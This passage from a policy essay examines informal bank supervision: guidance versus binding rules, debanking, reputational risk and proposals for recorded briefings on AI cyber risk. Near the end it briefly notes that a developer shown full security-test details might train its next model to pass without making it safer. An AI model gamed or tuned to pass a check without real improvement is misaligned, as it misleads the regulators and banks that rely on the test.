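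Formal rules can do badly by these standards too. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo (2026), who oversaw supervision at the Federal Reserve until 2017, calls the detail in bank capital rules almost mind-numbing. A small bank may understand an examiner's plain advice better than a published rule.

Stack's *An Administrative Jurisprudence* lists five rule-of-law requirements for government agencies: authorization, notice, justification, coherence and procedural fairness. Justification is an important addition because an agency has to give reasons for a new rule, while an examiner can ask a pointed question about a supplier without giving any.

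### Who bears the cost

Small banks pay more, relative to their size, to find out what a supervisor wants. If legal advice costs $60,000, it takes 3% of annual profit at a bank that earns $2 million and 0.003% at one that earns $2 billion. The largest banks can also ask the teams of examiners permanently assigned to them, and their chief executives may hear from the Treasury Secretary in person, as they did about Mythos. Georgetown Law's *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (2026) lists unequal access and influence among the threats to agencies' legitimacy. But informality can also help small banks, because an examiner can ask less of a bank with forty employees without rewriting a regulation.

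AI suppliers can lose sales without learning why. *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014) describes a toy company that sold small, powerful magnets called Buckyballs and went out of business after threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission. In July 2012 the commission asked shops to stop selling the magnets before it had proved its case, and the company closed that December. The magnets could badly injure children who swallowed them, but the company lost its customers before it got a hearing. The company knew why it had lost them, while an AI company might notice only that three banks had not renewed their contracts.

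The public loses the chance to comment, and often does not know there was anything to comment on. Tarullo points out that banks always notice when a supervisor is too strict, and can complain to the agency's leaders or a friendly member of Congress. Outsiders can rarely tell when a supervisor is too lenient. An agency's leaders can therefore weaken a rule without changing its text, which he calls "stealth deregulation". If they told examiners to stop checking the AI models that banks use to approve loans, applicants rejected by a faulty model would not know that the checks had stopped.

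### The case for informality

The boldest defence of informal steering was Wu's *Agency Threats* (2011), which argued that threats can be better than rules when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear. A rule made too early could lock a bad guess into law for years, while doing nothing would give up public oversight just as the industry takes shape. Wu thought informal methods were much harder to justify in settled industries. Thierer (2022) similarly argued that informal and experimental "soft law" fills a gap because neither Congress nor the agencies can keep pace with technology.

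One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), who told internet providers to let customers use the applications of their choice. The FCC later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. The company agreed to pay $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing. Brito objects that the FCC was in effect enforcing a speech, and that courts later found it had no authority to impose such requirements. Formal rules did not settle the matter either. The FCC later adopted, repealed and restored rules on the subject, and an appeals court struck down the latest version in January 2025.

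Another argument for discretion is that nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, the way an inspector can measure a factory's pollution. Banking rules therefore use stand-ins, such as a minimum level of capital, and a bank can meet them all while becoming more dangerous. Silicon Valley Bank quadrupled in size in a few years, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so most of its customers had reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. Its capital still looked healthy because the rules let it ignore losses on bonds it had not sold. According to Tarullo, regulators without supervisory discretion would have to set capital requirements considerably higher to get the same safety, and banks would then lend less or leave the lending to unregulated firms.

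The bank's supervisors had the discretion to intervene but were too slow to use it, so the bank's failure is better evidence that rules are not enough than that discretion works. Tarullo admits this, and he thinks the way agencies are organised makes such failures likely to recur. In his account, examiners protect their careers by working through their leaders' list of priorities, so they may press banks on small matters on the list and miss a serious danger that is not on it.

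Public debate does not always improve matters. In January 2006, regulators sought comments on proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property. Banks objected, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt economic growth. More than 500 banks failed over the next several years, many after heavy losses on commercial property. People who want loans today are much more likely to write to an agency than people who might suffer from a bank failure in five years.

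*Private Finance, Public Power* (Conti-Brown and Vanatta, 2026) describes supervisors' discretion as a "risk absorber" for the financial system. In the nineteenth century, discretion could also spare banks from harsher treatment. The OCC's main legal remedy was to close a bank, so a bank had reason to prefer an informal request. That argument is weaker now that regulators can choose from a range of orders and fines. The IMF's review of the book, *The Discretion Dilemma* (2025), adds that "without better data, discretion could become guesswork". Examiners currently have very little data on AI agents.

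### The critics' reply

Brito thinks Wu offers a false choice between making a rule and doing nothing. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start a rulemaking and abandon it later. The law also lets agencies skip public comment in an emergency. But Tarullo notes that courts have sometimes been reluctant to accept that justification, and often expect the agency to take comments afterwards. An inquiry also does little to protect anyone while it is under way.

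In *Against Jawboning*, Bambauer studied informal pressure by officials on internet companies over online content, often at or beyond the edge of the officials' legal authority. He found the practice common and hard to defend. The more the Constitution limits what a government may do formally, the less legitimate he considers its informal efforts. By this standard, an examiner could legitimately ask whether a model leaks customers' data, but would struggle to justify objecting to its political answers. Duffield (2022), in *Jawboning against Speech*, warned that officials who press the right middlemen can achieve almost anything a law could, and many things it could not.

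The banking industry's legal critique is mainly about secrecy. Tahyar (2019), a lawyer for large banks, told the Senate Banking Committee that supervision had drifted from the rule of law as "the zone of secrecy and discretion has widened". She called the unwritten part of supervision "secret lore" rather than law, because law in a democracy cannot be secret. Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter regulation, replied in its *AFR Submission to Senate Banking Committee April 30th Hearing* (2019) that it would be ironic to make supervisors' work harder after the 2008 crisis.

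Both could be right, since an agency can be more open without being more lenient. Tahyar predicted that openness would bring supervisors as much praise as criticism. Tarullo defends the discretion that the industry wants to limit, but he too wants agencies to publish their general guidance and usually to communicate with individual banks in writing.

### Does AI change too fast for rules?

Tarullo imagined guidance for banks that use AI instead of loan officers for small loans. Regulators might ask such a bank to compare the model's predictions with actual repayments every month. A binding rule could take a year or more, and he doubted it would be any good. If regulators wrote it in general terms, examiners would still have to judge each bank. If they wrote it precisely, they might ban useful models or demand tests that made no sense for some banks.

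This is a good argument about how to test a model, because the best tests keep changing, but a weaker one about a bank's basic duties. For example, a rule requiring every bank to be able to switch off an AI agent that moves money would make sense whichever model the agent used. Regulators could write that rule now and leave the details to guidance.

Speed is a weak justification for informally steering banks away from a supplier, because an informal warning may outlast the problem. Suppose an examiner hints in May that a model writes insecure code, and the developer fixes the problem in July. The regulator could add a correction to a published warning. If the hint was spoken, the bank may avoid the developer for years because nobody tells it about the fix.

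The warning about Mythos was too urgent to wait for a rule or an inquiry, but officials could have written to every bank on the day of the meeting. Keeping the warning secret would have done little to hinder hackers, because Anthropic publicly announced its restricted programme for Mythos that same day. A letter stating the danger would not have been a threat in Wu's sense, because he uses the word only for messages that warn of action by the agency.

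Wu's defence applies while an industry is changing rapidly. If AI models keep improving every few months, an exception meant for a new technology's early years could become permanent.

### When the government changes hands

Successive administrations have used informal pressure on banks for opposite ends. Under President Obama, Operation Choke Point targeted gun dealers, among others. In 2018 Citigroup decided on its own to stop working with shops that sold guns without certain safeguards, and two senators attacked it for doing so. In 2020, under President Trump, the acting head of the OCC sympathised with a senator who suggested that banks might be breaking the law by refusing to finance oil drilling in the Arctic. Under President Biden, the FDIC sent its pause letters about crypto-assets.

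Officials could cite reputational risk either to discourage banks from serving a group or to push them into serving it. Vullo cited "reputational risks" against the NRA. Tarullo imagined regulators citing the same risk to make banks lend to gun companies, on the grounds that refusing had upset people. He thought almost anything could count as a reputational risk, and that supervisors should not use their relationship with banks for such purposes.

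These disputes became known as the debanking controversy, after the practice of closing or refusing accounts because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful business. On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order giving the banking regulators 180 days to remove reputation risk from their guidance and manuals. He also gave them 120 days to look for financial institutions with past or current policies, "formal or informal", that encouraged politicised or unlawful debanking, and told them to take remedial action, including fines where the law allowed.

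The order could therefore protect banks from informal pressure and also punish them for having given in to it. A bank that dropped a gun dealer in 2014 because it thought its supervisor wanted it to could have faced questions from the same agency eleven years later. Fuller's full list includes a standard against retroactive laws, and informal steering can cause a similar problem because a bank that followed a hint may have no written rule to point to.

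The order concerned customers, but a bank could face the same trouble over AI suppliers. If it drops a developer because current officials dislike the company, their successors may ask whether the bank discriminated. The OCC and FDIC ban on using reputation risk is now a binding rule, so the agencies' next leaders would normally have to take public comments before repealing it. That gives an administration that wants its policy to last beyond its term good reason to prefer a rule.

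Presidents may soon have more control over bank supervisors. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down limits on the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. Tarullo expects the same reasoning to apply to the OCC and the FDIC, though another decision that day will probably protect the Federal Reserve. Agency heads whom the president can dismiss at any time have more reason to share the president's opinion of an AI company.

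Politicians in both parties have noticed the danger of informal pressure. Reason's *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* (2026) described a bill whose supporters had credible complaints about officials on both sides. According to AEI's *The JAWBONE Act*, the public can see a censorship law and challenge it in court, but pressure often comes in private calls and emails. However, the bill is about speech, and most of what examiners ask about AI does not concern speech.

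### Do firms cooperate less when the process is unfair?

In *Spontaneity and order*, a 2020 speech, Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that fair procedure builds respect for the law and makes people more likely to follow it. Some evidence from other industries supports this. *Trust and Compliance* (1994), by John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai, found that Australian nursing homes complied better after inspections in which their managers felt that the inspectors trusted them. But feeling trusted is not quite the same as getting a fair procedure, and better-run homes may have found it easier to get along with inspectors.

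No comparable study has tested whether banks follow guidance on AI less closely when they think the process is unfair. They might comply anyway, because supervisors have so much power over them, but tell their examiners less. A bank that expects an examiner to hold every admission against it may describe a failed AI experiment as briefly as it can. The agency could then get full compliance on paper while knowing less about what is happening at the bank.

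### What would help?

The most detailed proposal for official AI briefings is *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in Notice & Comment by Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School. Shah argues that the unrecorded April meeting exposed the banks to lawsuits. If hackers later broke into a bank, its shareholders could accuse the directors of ignoring a warning from the country's most senior financial officials, and investors could claim that the bank had failed to disclose a serious risk. With no written record, neither side could easily prove what the officials had said.

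Shah wants the Treasury, the bank regulators and the government's cybersecurity agency to issue joint guidance with four parts:

- The agencies would describe the conditions that justify a meeting, such as good evidence that a new model is much better than earlier ones at finding security flaws.
- They would specify who must attend, including the heads of the most important banks and of exposed energy and healthcare organisations.
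- They would send those organisations a confidential written summary by a deadline.
- Each organisation would pass the summary to its board's risk committee, record its response and include the findings in its regular security reviews.

The main objection to keeping records is that officials may say less if they expect to be quoted later, and lawyers can demand the records in court. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers already write their own versions of what the officials meant, and that the agencies cannot correct these versions. This reply is strong for a formal meeting with several chief executives but weaker for the hundreds of small conversations a large bank has with its examiners each year.

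Publishing records of officials' meetings may improve what they say but also make them more guarded. The Federal Reserve has published transcripts of its interest-rate meetings since the 1990s, with a delay of about five years. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found that less experienced members came better prepared once publication began, but became less willing to join in open debate. *The Transparency Tax* (Woods 2018) also argues that transparency has costs, even though it is critical to good government. Tarullo warns that if agencies published more supervisory information, supervisors might do more of their work informally.

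A reasonable compromise would be to keep records confidential at first and publish them later. The Federal Reserve has shown that this is possible by publishing many of its letters to Silicon Valley Bank after the bank failed. For an AI briefing, a two-year delay might be enough, because any security flaws discussed should be fixed by then. Officials could black out any that were not.

Shah's plan has other gaps. Guidance cannot legally compel an energy company's chief executive to attend a meeting, so he would need a binding rule or would have to rely on the kind of informal pressure he wants to reform. Sending the summary to every board could also lead firms to treat a warning as a supervisory expectation. Only the invited organisations would get the summary, which leaves out small banks and any AI company whose product the officials had discussed.

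Expiry dates would address guidance that outlives its purpose. The 2011 guidance on quantitative models lasted 15 years, and the Federal Reserve withdrew 78 outdated guidance documents in 2016. An agency could let its AI guidance lapse after two years unless it reissued the text and gave reasons. If the period were too short, though, banks would face the instability that Fuller warned about.

An agency could also promise to turn lasting guidance into a rule. Wu's argument supports this, because informality becomes harder to defend once an industry settles. After years of informal coordination on how banks should report cyber incidents, for example, bank regulators adopted a binding rule in 2021. But a strict deadline for replacing guidance would force agencies to write rules on subjects that don't suit rulemaking, such as how to test a new kind of model. It would be better to require the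 agency to publicly propose a rule, drop the guidance or explain why it needs more time.

To get agencies to keep such promises, Tarullo suggests that judges could defer more to a supervisor's decision if the agency's leaders had approved the general policy and the bank had access to a meaningful internal review. Agencies would then have a reason to treat banks fairly. The drawback is that a judge might have to study how an entire agency works to decide a dispute about one bank.

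None of this would help AI suppliers much unless they also got reasons and a right of reply. If an agency told twenty banks that a model had failed a security test, it could send the developer the same findings without the banks' names, and pass the developer's answer to the banks. In an emergency, it could warn the banks first and hear from the developer within two weeks. It might have to withhold some details of the test so that the developer couldn't train its next model to pass without making it any safer. A right of reply would cover only the findings that an agency writes down, so a developer would still not hear about a question that an examiner asked one bank in conversation.
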